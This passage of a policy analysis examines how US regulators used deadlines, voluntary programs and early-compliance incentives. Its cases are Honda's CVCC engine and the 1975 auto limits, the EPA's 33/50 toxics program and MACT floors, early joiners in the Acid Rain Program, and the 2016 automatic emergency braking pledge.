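A single national limit between the two interim levels would have forced the least advanced carmakers to fit catalysts to most of their cars, while the leaders might have needed few. Using California as a trial required every company to learn to make catalysts, but on a scale where mistakes would do less damage.

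### Honda's engine

Honda already had an engine that met the original 1975 limits without a catalyst. It had presented the engine, called CVCC (compound vortex controlled combustion), in Tokyo in October 1972. A spark lights a fuel-rich mixture in a small chamber beside the cylinder, and the flame spreads into a much leaner mixture in the cylinder. According to *Research and Development of the Honda CVCC Engine*, this lets the engine burn a lean mixture steadily and reduces emissions of hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides.

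The clearest evidence that some carmaker could meet the 1975 limits came from the EPA's tests of Hondas. Ruckelshaus wrote that every Honda the agency had tested met the limits "with ease". Because Honda's system changed the combustion chamber instead of relying on a catalyst, he saw no reason to expect it to deteriorate faster than existing engines.

Honda made small cars, and critics said its engine lacked the power for anything larger. Honda responded by converting American cars, and reported that a modified Chevrolet Vega, a compact, met the limits and used less fuel. It then presented the first results from a full-size Chevrolet and announced that it had converted a second, though the EPA had not verified that claim when Ruckelshaus made his decision.

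The EPA tested a converted full-size car later that year. Curbside Classic's *1973 Chevrolet Impala Sport Coupe* (2016), an article on a car enthusiasts' website, recounts how GM's chief executive had dismissed the CVCC as suited to "some little toy motorcycle engine". Honda bought an Impala with a 5.7-litre V8, flew it to Japan, fitted new cylinder heads and a new intake manifold, and sent it back. The car kept its original power and met the 1975 limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, but it emitted more nitrogen oxides than the standard car and had covered only about 3,000 miles when it arrived. The test showed that the system could work in a big car, but not how it would perform there after 50,000 miles or whether it could meet the much stricter nitrogen oxide limit due in 1976.

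Time was a bigger obstacle than size. Ruckelshaus thought the other carmakers would need considerably more than five years to convert their factories, and even Honda did not expect American companies to build cars with its system by 1975. Honda's success therefore did not show that the whole industry could meet the deadline. Ruckelshaus suggested that large numbers of 1975 cars could probably have met the limits if American companies had started work on such engines early in 1971, though he admitted this was hindsight.

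### After the delay

Carmakers introduced catalysts in 1975, but Congress and the EPA postponed the original limits several times. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977 scheduled the hydrocarbon limit for 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit for 1981, and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

These postponements weaken the court's comparison of harms. The court had treated the 1976 deadline as absolute, so it counted the harm from only one extra year. The delay lasted five years for hydrocarbons and six for carbon monoxide. If five years of delay do five times the harm of one, then in the nine-to-one example the EPA would need to be only about 64% sure to justify refusing a suspension. The first suspension may not have caused the later ones, since Daniels describes growing opposition to the law after the 1973 oil embargo. But an agency weighing a one-year delay should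 also consider how likely that delay is to lead to another.

According to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), the 1970 law led carmakers to introduce the first catalysts in 1975 and, in 1981, a type that also controls nitrogen oxides. In *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, Gerard and Lave (2005) use the episode to examine what such policies need to work. Lee and colleagues found from patent records that the standards prompted innovation and that American firms became more innovative relative to their foreign rivals.

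The EPA was right in 1972 that catalysts could be made to work, but its evidence was too weak to show that the industry would be ready by 1975. A year later, the agency's own figures showed that cars making up as much as about a third of sales might still fail to meet the limits. The companies were right that a sudden nationwide launch was risky but wrong that the technology was unavailable. No one knows whether they could have met the original limits in 1976, because further postponements meant they never had to try.

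## Toxic emissions in the United States: a voluntary program, then rules based on the best plants

For cars, Congress set an emissions limit and left the industry to find a way to meet it. For toxic air pollution from factories, Congress used the Clean Air Act Amendments, passed in November 1990, to tell the EPA to find out what the cleanest plants already achieved and make the others match it. Three months later, before any of the new standards existed, the EPA launched the 33/50 Program, a voluntary program for 17 chemicals that the standards would eventually cover. Economists still disagree about how much the program achieved.

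### Seventeen chemicals

Manufacturers already had to report their toxic releases every year to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. The EPA picked 17 chemicals from it, including benzene, toluene, lead and mercury, and asked companies to cut the total by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. These were national goals. Each company set its own target and timetable, or made only a general promise, and the EPA could not penalise companies that fell short. The EPA offered participants technical help, certificates and good publicity.

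In its final record of the program, the EPA (1999) counted 10,167 companies with eligible plants. It contacted 7,555 of them, and 1,294 companies joined. They made up 13% of the eligible companies but accounted for 62% of the 1988 total.

The total covers what plants released on site and what they sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal. It fell from 1,496 million pounds in 1988 to 748 million in 1994, so the country reached the 50% goal a year early. The EPA could compare 779 companies' pledges with their 1988 figures, and 593 of those companies had met their pledges by 1995. The other 186 had pledged to cut 54 million pounds but cut 14 million, and their releases rose slightly after 1990.

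Companies reported all these figures themselves. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, found in *Toxic Substances* (1994) that neither the EPA nor the states had to check them. A company could also change its estimating method from one year to the next. One Virginia plant reported that its methanol releases fell from 6.1 million pounds to 2.4 million in a year, but state officials traced the drop to such a change. Methanol was not one of the 17 chemicals, but the program took its data from the same inventory.

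Even accurate totals would have helped little in setting a limit for a particular kind of plant, because a company could meet its pledge by cutting whichever chemical was cheapest to cut, at whichever plant was easiest to change. Sending waste to be recycled or burned for energy also counted as a reduction, because the program did not track those shipments.

### Which companies joined

The economists Seema Arora and Timothy Cason compared about 1,100 companies that had joined with roughly 6,000 that had not. They reported in *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* (Resources, 1994) that companies were more likely to join if they were large, released a lot of the 17 chemicals, or released many different ones. Participation was also higher in industries that had many competitors, spent more on research, or spent more on advertising, which the economists used as a sign of contact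 with consumers.

Their later article, *Why Do Firms Volunteer to Exceed Environmental Regulations* (1996), concluded that the program had strong potential because the biggest polluters were the most likely to join. That pattern helps a program meant to reduce total national emissions, but it gives regulators less evidence about whether small companies can comply.

Arora and Cason also found that, in some circumstances, companies with high releases per dollar of sales were less likely to join. Switching to other chemicals or processes would have cost them more relative to their sales. This resembles the ten-firm example, in which the firms with the highest costs stayed out.

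The EPA influenced who joined by concentrating on the 509 companies with the largest releases. Of these, 64% joined, compared with less than 14% of the other companies it contacted.

The prospect of binding rules also led companies to join. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that chemical companies had strong incentives to join if they could avoid future liabilities and the costs of complying with mandatory rules. Public recognition also encouraged companies to join. Participation lowered their current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profitability, so a regulator looking only at the first few years' accounts would have overestimated the burden.

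Later evidence on this motive is mixed. Three studies of individual plants tested whether the coming air standards encouraged participation. According to Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, only one of the three found that plants were more likely to join if more of their releases were pollutants that the standards would cover. (Neha Khanna, who wrote this paper, is not the Madhu Khanna of the 1999 study.)

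Companies may also have hoped for gentler enforcement, although the EPA promised that joining would make no difference. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, followed 319 manufacturing companies from 1989 to 1995 and found that companies joined partly because they expected less scrutiny, and that they did receive less. They measured inspections and enforcement under the Clean Air Act, which is more relevant to a program mostly about air pollution than the fines Arora and Cason had examined under the Toxic Substances Control Act. Arora and Cason had seen no sign of favouritism in those fines. Eight of the 23 companies fined in 1993 belonged to the program, and those eight received the highest fines.

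### How much the program caused

GAO did not think the program had caused the whole reduction. About 40% of the cuts reported by 1992 had happened before the program began, and companies outside it had made 26% of them. EPA officials said they had chosen 1988 as the baseline because it was the most recent year with accurate data, and because they wanted to recognise companies' earlier efforts.

The Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty, also helped. Under it, the United States banned production of two of the 17 chemicals, which damage the ozone layer, from 1996. These two accounted for about 22% of the total fall in emissions between 1988 and 1995. Emissions of the other 15 still fell by 50% over that period. From 1990 to 1995 they fell by 40%, compared with 25% for other chemicals in the inventory.

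The EPA's totals also show how fast releases were falling before the program. Converted to average annual rates, they look like this:

| Average fall per year | 1988–1990 | 1990–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that joined | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| Companies that stayed out | 3.6% | 8.5% |

Companies that joined cut their releases faster than those that stayed out, but they had been doing so before the program existed. Cuts then sped up by 3.8 percentage points a year among members and by 4.9 points among non-members. This rough comparison gives no sign that joining made a difference, although two years is a short time to establish a trend. The program may also have influenced companies that never joined, as the EPA believed. Arora and Cason suggested that safer substitute chemicals had become easier for everyone to buy. If the program did influence non-members, comparing them with members would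 understate its effect.

Arora and Cason had argued that the program changed companies' behaviour. Their evidence was that before it began, emissions of the 17 chemicals had been falling more slowly than those of other chemicals, by 16% compared with 24% between 1988 and 1990. The EPA later recalculated the figures using the same list of chemicals in every year and got 15% and 14%, which would mean that emissions of the 17 chemicals had not been falling more slowly.

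More detailed studies reach different conclusions. Khanna and Damon allowed for differences between companies that joined and companies that did not, and still found a statistically significant fall in releases due to the program from 1991 to 1993. Vidovic and Khanna (2007) covered more industries and found that the effect disappeared after allowing for cuts made before the program and for trends affecting all companies, according to Bi and Khanna's *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (2008). Innes and Sam also allowed for those trends, but studied a broader range of manufacturers and found that the program did reduce pollution.

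Shanti Gamper-Rabindran's 2006 study left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals. Bi and Khanna summarise it as finding that the program reduced some kinds of releases in some industries but had no effect in others. Gamper-Rabindran also said companies might have cut their reported releases by recycling more of their waste.

The EPA counted a whole company as a participant even if only one of its plants took part. In a 2011 paper, Vidovic and Khanna studied 2,034 plants owned by 197 participating companies. Only 126 of the plants had made their own commitments. Between 1991 and 1995, these 126 plants cut their releases by 46%, and the others cut theirs by 43%. After statistical adjustments, they found no effect from a plant's own commitment. But this comparison would have missed any cuts that a company ordered at all its plants, because both groups of plants belonged to participating companies.

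*Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) also used data on individual plants but reached the opposite conclusion. Participating plants cut their releases significantly faster than others, though the effect looked weaker when the researchers counted whole companies as participants. Their sample, unlike Vidovic and Khanna's, included plants whose parent companies had stayed out of the program. The program probably caused some reductions, but it is unclear how large they were.

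### The best-performing 12%

The 1990 law listed 189 toxic air pollutants and told the EPA to write what became known as maximum achievable control technology standards, industry by industry. The agency had up to ten years to finish, and plants generally had up to three years to comply with each standard.

Every standard has a minimum strictness, called the floor. For existing plants, the floor is the average emission limit achieved by the best-performing 12% of plants for which the EPA has data, or by the best five in a category of fewer than 30 plants. New plants must match the best-controlled similar plant. The D.C. Circuit noted in *Sierra Club v. EPA* that these floors apply "without regard to either costs" or the other factors the EPA normally considers. The agency may set a standard stricter than the floor, and it weighs cost only when deciding whether to do so.

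Congress gave the EPA so little choice because in the previous 20 years the agency had listed only eight toxic air pollutants and set standards for seven. Under the new law, the EPA no longer had to prove how dangerous each pollutant was. It also no longer had to show that the plants behind a floor were typical, as the court had demanded in the lime case, because the law deliberately based floors on the best plants.

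The phrase about available data leaves some room for self-selection. Suppose an industry has 200 plants but the EPA has data on only 50. The floor is then based on six plants instead of 24. If the 50 belong mainly to companies that monitored their emissions because they were proud of them, the floor will be stricter than it would have been with complete data. If the EPA mainly collected data from plants with known problems, the floor will be more lenient.

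Congress also excluded from the average any plant that first reached the lowest achievable emission rate in the last 18 months before the EPA proposed the standard or the last 30 months before it issued the final version, whichever period starts later. That rate is a very strict level taken from another part of the Act. A plant that reaches it just before the rule therefore does not make the rule stricter for everyone else. This reduces one incentive to hold back on cutting emissions, though plants that reached the rate earlier still count toward the average. *Sec. 7429* of the same title of the US Code, which covers waste incinerators, has a similar exclusion.

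### Six extra years

Congress wanted some plants to move early, so the Early Reductions Program offered the six-year extension described at the start in return for deep early cuts. According to *Permits for Early Reductions Sources* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), a plant with an extension still received a permit with its own enforceable emission limit.

Few plants took part. GAO found that by September 1994 the EPA had 40 active applications and had approved 12, on the condition that the plants demonstrate the cuts. EPA officials estimated that fewer than 10% of eligible plants were participating. In organic chemicals, the first large industry to face a standard, 53 plants applied and 33 withdrew, leaving 20 of the roughly 370 plants that the standard covered, or about 5%.

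Plants had to document their emissions in a past year, normally 1987, which discouraged many from joining. One company had tracked its emissions by computer since before 1987 and still expected to spend more than 900 staff hours putting the figures into the form the EPA wanted. Plants with poor records faced an even harder job. The program therefore favoured companies with good records, whether or not they could cut emissions most cheaply.

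The EPA was also late in issuing standards, which gave everyone more time and made a six-year extension less valuable. Some states might impose stricter limits than the federal ones, and plants would have to meet those anyway. Chemical companies were reluctant to buy equipment before the rule was final, in case it called for a different technology.

The voluntary 33/50 Program accepted almost any promise, so nearly 1,300 companies joined, but nobody had to verify their figures. The Early Reductions Program, also voluntary, required proof and enforceable limits, so its evidence would have been much better, but it came from a few dozen plants. GAO reported that the EPA was considering easier terms, such as measuring cuts from current emissions or requiring a particular technology.

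### Three plants and two pollutants

A plant can be among the best for one pollutant and among the worst for another. Suppose, for simplicity, that an industry has three plants and the best plant for each pollutant sets the floor for that pollutant.

| Emissions | Mercury | Dust |
|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 1 | 9 |
| Plant B | 9 | 1 |
| Plant C | 5 | 5 |
| Floor, chosen separately for each pollutant | 1 | 1 |

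Plant A sets the mercury floor and plant B sets the dust floor, but none of the three plants meets both. The data prove that a plant can emit only 1 unit of mercury or only 1 unit of dust, but not that any plant can do both at once.

Whether the combination is feasible depends on why each plant does well. If plant A removes mercury with one piece of equipment and plant B removes dust with another, plant A can probably buy plant B's equipment. It would then pay for both, while neither plant's current costs include both. The two controls can also interfere with each other. Activated carbon, for example, captures mercury but adds particles that the dust filter must then catch. If plant A does well because its raw material is low in mercury but unusually dusty, other plants may struggle to match its mercury emissions, and it may struggle to match plant B's dust emissions.

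The EPA could instead choose the best plant overall. Then at least one plant would meet every limit, but the agency would have to decide how to compare pollutants. All three plants emit 10 units in total, so they tie if mercury and dust count equally. If a unit of mercury counts as much as ten units of dust, plant A ranks best with a score of 19, against 55 for plant C and 91 for plant B. The floor would be 1 for mercury and 9 for dust, and plant A would not have to reduce its dust. The EPA has objected to the whole-plant method because it can let mediocre control of some pollutants into the standard.

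The D.C. Circuit has largely sided with the stricter reading of the law. In 2001, in a case about cement kilns and incinerators that burn hazardous waste, it held that floors must reflect what the best performers actually achieve, rejecting the EPA's argument that every plant using the chosen technology had to be able to meet them. In 2007 it threw out a rule for brick and ceramics kilns, partly because the EPA had looked only at pollution controls and ignored other reasons for low emissions, such as cleaner clay. In *U.S. Sugar Corp. v. EPA* (2016), a case about industrial boilers, the court allowed the agency to choose the best performers separately for each pollutant.

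Supporters of this approach reply that Congress meant the floor to force laggards to improve, and a floor that most plants could easily meet would change little. In their view, it does not matter that no plant yet meets every limit, because plants have up to three years to combine methods that others have already proved separately. This argument is good when the methods are compatible, but weaker when a plant's result depends on something the others cannot buy. The law does not require the EPA to distinguish between these cases when it sets the floor.

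The law lets the EPA divide an industry into classes, types and sizes of plant and set a floor for each. A judge in the brick case suggested that this could help plants for which the floor would be prohibitively expensive or physically impossible to meet. In the example, if plants A and B used different processes, the EPA could put them in different groups, and each would only have to match the best of its own kind. Dividing the industry too finely would defeat the purpose, however. If each of the three plants had its own group, each would be its own best performer and none would have to improve.

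### Allowing for variation

Even the plant that sets a floor does not emit exactly the same amount every day. If its tests average 1, roughly half of them will be above 1, so a limit of exactly 1 would put the best plant in the country in regular violation. The EPA therefore adds an allowance for variability. It often uses a formula called the upper prediction limit:

limit = mean + t × s × √(1/n + 1/m)

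Here s is the standard deviation of the test results, n is the number of results, and m is the number of test runs that inspectors will average to check compliance. The multiplier t comes from statistical tables and depends on the EPA's chosen confidence level and how much data it has. The agency usually aims for 99% confidence that the average of the best performers' future tests will fall below the limit.

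Suppose the best plants' tests average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and inspectors average three runs. With ten test results, t is 2.82 and the limit is about 1.74. With only four, t rises to 4.54 and the limit to about 2.39, even though the plants' emissions are the same. Having less early data therefore makes the limit more lenient, which works against the self-selection bias from using only the best plants.

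In the three-plant example, an allowance of this size raises both floors from 1 to 1.74, so plants A and B would no longer risk violating the limits they set. Plant A would still emit 9 units of dust, more than five times the limit, so the allowance solves only the problem of day-to-day variation.

Courts have accepted the principle since a 1999 case on medical waste incinerators, when the D.C. Circuit said the EPA could estimate how the best plants would perform in the worst foreseeable conditions. The court sent the prediction formula back for a better explanation in 2013 and accepted it in 2016. But in the brick case it did not let the EPA use the highest emissions of any plant in the top group as its allowance for variability, because differences between good plants don't measure how much one plant's emissions vary over time.

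### After the standards

*Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* (Fraas and Egorenkov, 2018) examined five of the most expensive standards from the first round, issued between 1995 and 2000. Its estimates suggest that plants in two industries (printing and publishing, and pulp and paper) made important cuts in toxic emissions between the publication of a standard and the date it took effect. During that period, companies knew the exact limits they would face, which is what the chemical companies had told GAO they were waiting for.

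More recently, the government has excused some plants from complying. According to the EPA's *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information*, the president can exempt a plant for up to two years, and renew the exemption, if the technology to meet a standard is not available and the exemption is in the interests of national security. The EPA invited companies to apply in March 2025. By that December, 188 plants had two-year exemptions and another 358 were eligible, according to *Trump Administration Clean Air Act Exemptions Increase Toxic Air Pollution for Millions* (2025) by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns against the exemptions.

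Most of these exemptions concern revisions made in 2024, some of which go beyond the original floors, so they do not show that the best-plant method set impossible limits. An exemption also does not show that a particular plant could not have complied, because the law does not require a plant to try the technology and fail before the president exempts it.

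## Power plants that joined the US Acid Rain Program early

The 1990 law behind the toxic emission standards also created the Acid Rain Program, which aimed to cut power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions to about half their 1980 level. Utilities received free allowances, based largely on how much fuel they had burned in 1985–87, and had to surrender one for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. They could use an allowance in its designated year, save it for a later one or sell it.

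The program applied to generating units, each made up of a boiler and its generator. From 1995 it covered 263 large, dirty units, which received enough allowances to emit 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide for every million British thermal units (a measure of heat) in the fuel they had burned in 1985–87. From 2000 it covered more than 2,100 units, at roughly 1.2 pounds. A utility that owned or operated any of the first 263 units could also enter its other units before 2000, under the law's substitution provision. Those units then received allowances and had to surrender them like the rest.

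Every unit due to enter the program had to install continuous emission monitors by 1995, even if it could wait until 2000 to join. Researchers could therefore use measured emissions to compare the units that joined early with those that did not, whereas the 33/50 Program had relied on companies' own unchecked estimates.

### Allowances for past emissions

The EPA could not know what a unit would have emitted if it had stayed out, so it calculated a joining unit's allowances from historical data. It multiplied the unit's average fuel use in 1985–87 by the lowest of four emission rates: the actual rate in 1985, the permitted rate in 1985, the higher of the actual rates in 1989 and 1990, and the strictest limit for 1995–99 already set by November 1990. An earlier version used only the two 1985 rates, but the EPA tightened it after environmental groups complained that units would receive allowances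 they did not need. Even the tighter rule used no emissions data from after 1990, so switching to cleaner coal in 1992 did not reduce a unit's allowances.

Suppose a unit's past level is 100 tons, so it receives 100 allowances for joining. If it already emits only 70 tons, it gains 30 allowances for doing nothing. More generally, a unit's gain from joining is

price × (allowances − emissions if it stays out) + (price − cost per ton cut) × tons cut

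The table applies this to three units when an allowance sells for $100.

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowances, based on past emissions | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Emissions if it stays out | 70 | 100 | 120 |
| Cuts it could make at $60 a ton | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Gain from joining | $3,000 | $800 | −$400 |

Units A and B join. Unit B spends $1,200 to cut 20 tons, or $60 a ton, and unit A cuts nothing. Together they emit 50 tons less than their past level, so dividing the spending by that drop gives a misleading $24 a ton. Unit C could cut twice as many tons as unit B at the same price, but it stays out because its emissions have grown by 20 tons, which it would have to cover first. A regulator might wrongly conclude that unit C's costs were high.

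Economists call this adverse selection, where an offer attracts people or firms who gain from it for reasons that whoever makes the offer cannot see. In the ten-firm example, firms joined only because compliance was cheap for them. A reward for joining early gives units another reason to join, so their results no longer show mainly what compliance costs.

### Which units joined

The main evidence on how plants chose whether to join early comes from the economist Juan-Pablo Montero's working paper *Voluntary Compliance with Market-Based Environmental Policy*, a version of which appeared in the Journal of Political Economy in 1999. Montero used data on emissions, fuel use, equipment and coal contracts from 1985 through 1995, the program's first year. Of the 620 generating units that could have joined, 182 did. They belonged to 42 utilities and increased the generating capacity in the program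 by 47%.

| Sulphur dioxide, thousand tons | 1985 | 1990 | 1993 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 263 units that had to take part | 9,302 | 8,683 | 7,579 | 4,445 |
| 182 units that joined | 1,377 | 1,272 | 973 | 853 |
| 438 units that stayed out | 2,104 | 2,386 | 2,505 | 2,884 |

Emissions from the units that joined early had already fallen 29% between 1985 and 1993, while emissions from the units that stayed out had risen 19%. Joining can't explain much of the drop, because the EPA opened applications only in February 1993 and needed at least six months to approve them. The main cause was cheaper rail transport, which let Midwestern plants buy low-sulphur coal from Wyoming's Powder River Basin. Some states had also tightened their own limits.

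Montero then estimated how different characteristics affected a unit's chance of joining, using 316 coal-fired units with detailed cost data. The table shows the effect of raising one characteristic by one standard deviation and leaving the others at their averages.

| Coal-fired unit | Estimated chance of joining |
|---|---|
| Average in every respect | 32% |
| More surplus allowances for its size | 84% |
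| Higher emission rate in 1993 | 70% |
| More likely to face high costs under later nitrogen oxide limits | 49% |

Surplus allowances had the largest effect on whether a unit joined early. Montero treated a high emission rate as a sign that cuts would be cheap, because a unit burning dirty coal can more easily find cleaner fuel nearby. This measure worked better than the EPA's 1991 engineering estimates of each unit's costs, which had become unreliable as the coal market changed.

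The nitrogen oxide result reflects another reward for joining. Units with certain types of boiler that joined by January 1995 never had to meet the stricter nitrogen oxide limits due in 2000. Of the 124 joiners with such boilers, 104 qualified. One year in the program was enough to secure the exemption, and some owners enrolled units that they expected to be well short of sulphur dioxide allowances. These decisions are therefore weak evidence about the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide.

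According to the MIT economist Denny Ellerman (2003), in *Ex Post Evaluation of Tradable Permits*, utilities had until 30 November each year to decide whether a unit would take part that year, by which time they knew most of its emissions. Some units moved in and out depending on whether they had emitted less than their allowances. More than 200 units took part at some point, but only 110 did so in all five years. EPA's *1999 Compliance Report* (2000) shows the number of participating units falling from 182 in 1995 to 125 in 1999, when they used only 52% of their allowances. Because owners could withdraw units that had emitted more than their allowances, this percentage is a poor guide to how an ordinary unit would have performed.

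Industrial plants could join under a separate scheme, but by 1999 only 10 units had done so. Atkeson, in *Joint Implementation*, attributes the difference from utilities mainly to the cost of monitoring. Utilities had to buy monitors anyway, while most factories would have had to buy them just to join. The low turnout is therefore evidence that monitoring was expensive for factories, not that cutting emissions was.

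### Real cuts and surplus allowances

In 1995 the joiners received 1,329,000 allowances and emitted 853,000 tons, a gap of 476,000 tons. Montero's estimates imply that about 226,000 tons of this gap came from emission cuts and about 250,000 were surplus allowances, beyond what the joiners would have emitted anyway. Montero predicted each unit's 1995 emission rate from its 1993 rate, its distance from the Powder River Basin, state limits and other characteristics. The joiners' actual rates were about 21% lower than predicted.

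The 95% range for the real cut runs from 74,000 to 378,000 tons, so the surplus could be anywhere from about 100,000 to 400,000 allowances. The method assumes that joining caused all of the unexplained fall after 1993. After accounting for coal prices and the other factors, Montero found no sign that joiners had already been improving faster than similar units between 1988 and 1993, which supports the assumption.

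The units that joined early showed that some units outside the first group could cut emissions cheaply. Drawing on earlier studies, Montero estimated that their cuts cost about $55 a ton, when an allowance cost $129 on average. This doesn't establish whether the 438 units that stayed out could also have made cheap cuts. Some were already fairly clean and had few cheap cuts left. Others, like unit C, may have had cheap cuts available but too few allowances to make joining worthwhile.

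### Whether the provision was worth having

Cuts at the joining units replaced more expensive cuts elsewhere, saving $74 on each of 226,000 tons, or $16.7 million. The surplus allowances saved utilities another $32.3 million, because each one let a plant avoid a cut costing about $129. But each surplus allowance also permitted an extra ton of pollution. If a ton does $300 of harm and utilities used the surplus in 2000, the harm discounted to 1995 at 8% is about $51 million. On those assumptions, the provision made society about $2 million worse off.

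The 95% range for that result runs from a loss of $25 million to a gain of $21 million, so the provision could have done slightly more good than harm. The answer depends more on the estimated harm from a ton of sulphur dioxide. With the EPA's estimate of $2,326 a ton, which counts only effects on health, the loss is several hundred million dollars. None of these figures includes the EPA's administrative costs, and the agency spent much of its effort on this provision and related ones.

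Both effects were small relative to the whole program. The joiners' real cuts were less than 6% of the total reduction in 1995, and Ellerman estimates that surplus allowances were about 3% of those issued from 1995 to 1999. Ellerman concludes that the voluntary provisions were not worth the extra administrative work, but does not extend this conclusion to greenhouse gases.

A stricter allocation would have removed real emission cuts along with the surplus. If the three units in the example received 70 allowances each, unit A would gain nothing by joining, but unit B would lose $2,200 and stay out, so its real cut would disappear. With 120 allowances each, all three would join and cut a total of 60 tons, but units A and B would hold 70 surplus allowances. In *Optimal Design of a Phase-in Emissions Trading Program with Voluntary Compliance Options*, Montero (1997) finds that a regulator can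 avoid this trade-off only if it can also set the allowances of the units that must take part. It could then subtract the joiners' surplus from those units' allocations and leave the total unchanged. In the Acid Rain Program, the law had already fixed most of those allocations.

The EPA could not easily have predicted the surplus. Montero attributes much of the loss to the unexpected spread of Powder River Basin coal and notes that the provision may have looked worthwhile in 1990.

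### When every unit had to comply

Congress had written the limits for 2000 into the 1990 law, so the early joiners' results could not change them. Complying in 2000, the first year of full coverage, was also easier than it looks because units could use allowances they had saved. Ellerman studied 375 units that had been in the program before 2000 and found that their allowances per unit of fuel fell by 53% between 1999 and 2000, while their emission rates fell by only 10%. Almost every unit complied, though many still emitted well above 1.2 pounds.

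Forecasters greatly overestimated the program's cost. Around 1990, they expected the full program to cost between $2.3 billion and $6 billion a year. By the early 2000s, the two most careful studies put the cost in 2010 at $1.0 billion and $1.4 billion. Early forecasts of allowance prices for 1995–99 mostly ranged from $250 to $400, but the actual price fell as low as $65 in 1996 and never rose much above $200 through 2002. One of the two studies attributed 80% of the fall in the cost of cutting emissions to cheaper low-sulphur coal and 20% to better technology. Most of the saving therefore didn't come from learning that early compliance could have produced.

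The joiners' costs were misleading in the other direction. They averaged $55 a ton, far below the roughly $200 price of an allowance at its peaks in 1999 and 2001. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because a market price reflects the most expensive cut that utilities still find worth making, not the average one. But a regulator who had taken $55 as typical would still have greatly underestimated costs.

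Trading among all the units also saved less than forecasters had expected. *The Market for Sulfur Dioxide Allowances* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2015) estimates that trading saved about $250 million in 2002 compared with a uniform emission standard that produced the same total emissions. Earlier studies had predicted savings of $784 million and $1.92 billion a year. Chan and colleagues think one reason for the gap was that many units did not choose the cheapest way to comply. Trading still made the rule feasible for units that found cuts difficult. Purchased allowances covered about 38% of emissions in 2002.

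The most useful evidence on deep cuts came from units that were required to take part. Scrubbers can remove 95% or more of a unit's sulphur dioxide. By 1995, utilities had installed them for the program at 26 of the 263 units in the first, mandatory group, but at none of the units that joined voluntarily. Ellerman compares the scrubbers' actual cost with the forecast.

| Cost per ton removed by a scrubber | |
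|---|---|
| Forecast before the program | $464 |
| First scrubbers, from 1995 | $286 |
| Later scrubbers, around 2000 | $204 |

The first scrubbers cost as much to build as forecasters had expected. They cost less than expected per ton of sulfur dioxide removed because utilities ran them for more hours and spent much less on operating them. Construction costs fell only with the later scrubbers, partly because many of these were added to plants that already had one.

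## Automatic emergency braking, from the 2016 pledge to the 2024 rule

The units that joined the Acid Rain Program early were a minority with their own reasons for joining, a problem that largely disappears when a whole industry signs a pledge. By March 2016, 20 carmakers that together made more than 99% of the cars sold in the United States had promised to fit automatic emergency braking (AEB) to nearly all of them. AEB uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect an imminent crash, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver does not react. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, issued a rule requiring a much more capable version. All 20 companies had kept their promise by then, but it was so modest that keeping it was little evidence of whether they could meet the rule.

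### What the carmakers promised

NHTSA worked out the pledge with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. The carmakers agreed that by the production year beginning in September 2022, AEB would be standard on virtually all cars and light trucks with a loaded weight of up to 8,500 pounds. They had three more years for vehicles between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds, mostly large pickups and vans.

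According to IIHS (2016), a system qualified under the pledge if it slowed the car by at least 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. A car could therefore pass despite hitting the target at 20 mph in the faster test and 7 mph in the slower one. The car also needed a forward collision warning, which alerts the driver but does not brake. The pledge did not cover pedestrians.

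The main argument for a pledge was that it would work faster than a rule. NHTSA thought 2025 was the earliest it could realistically put a rule into effect, three years after the pledge's deadline. IIHS estimated that having AEB three years sooner would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries. Insurers also wanted AEB on many cars so that they could measure its effect on claims and decide whether to offer discounts.

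The binding rule will not take effect until well after 2025, so the pledge brought basic AEB to most cars at least six years before the law will require it. The pledge may have widened that gap, since voluntary programs can make a rule seem less urgent. But in November 2021, before the carmakers' deadline, Congress still ordered NHTSA to write one.

### Who finished early and who finished late

Each company reported its progress every year. NHTSA published the first results, for vehicles built in the year to August 2017, and IIHS published the later ones. The table shows the percentage of each company's vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds that had a qualifying system. Some figures repeat the previous year's because a company could stop reporting once it reached 95%.

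| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 96 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| Audi | 73 | 87 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Volvo | 68 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| BMW | 58 | 49 | 84 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Toyota | 56 | 90 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Subaru | 47 | 57 | 84 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
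| Volkswagen | 36 | 69 | 92 | 98 | 98 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Mazda | 24 | 61 | 80 | 96 | 96 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Hyundai | 9 | 18 | 78 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Honda | 30 | 61 | 86 | 94 | 96 | 93 | 100 |
| Ford | 2 | 6 | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Nissan | 14 | 78 | 86 | 93 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Mitsubishi | 3 | 6 | 5 | 39 | 92 | 99 | 100 |
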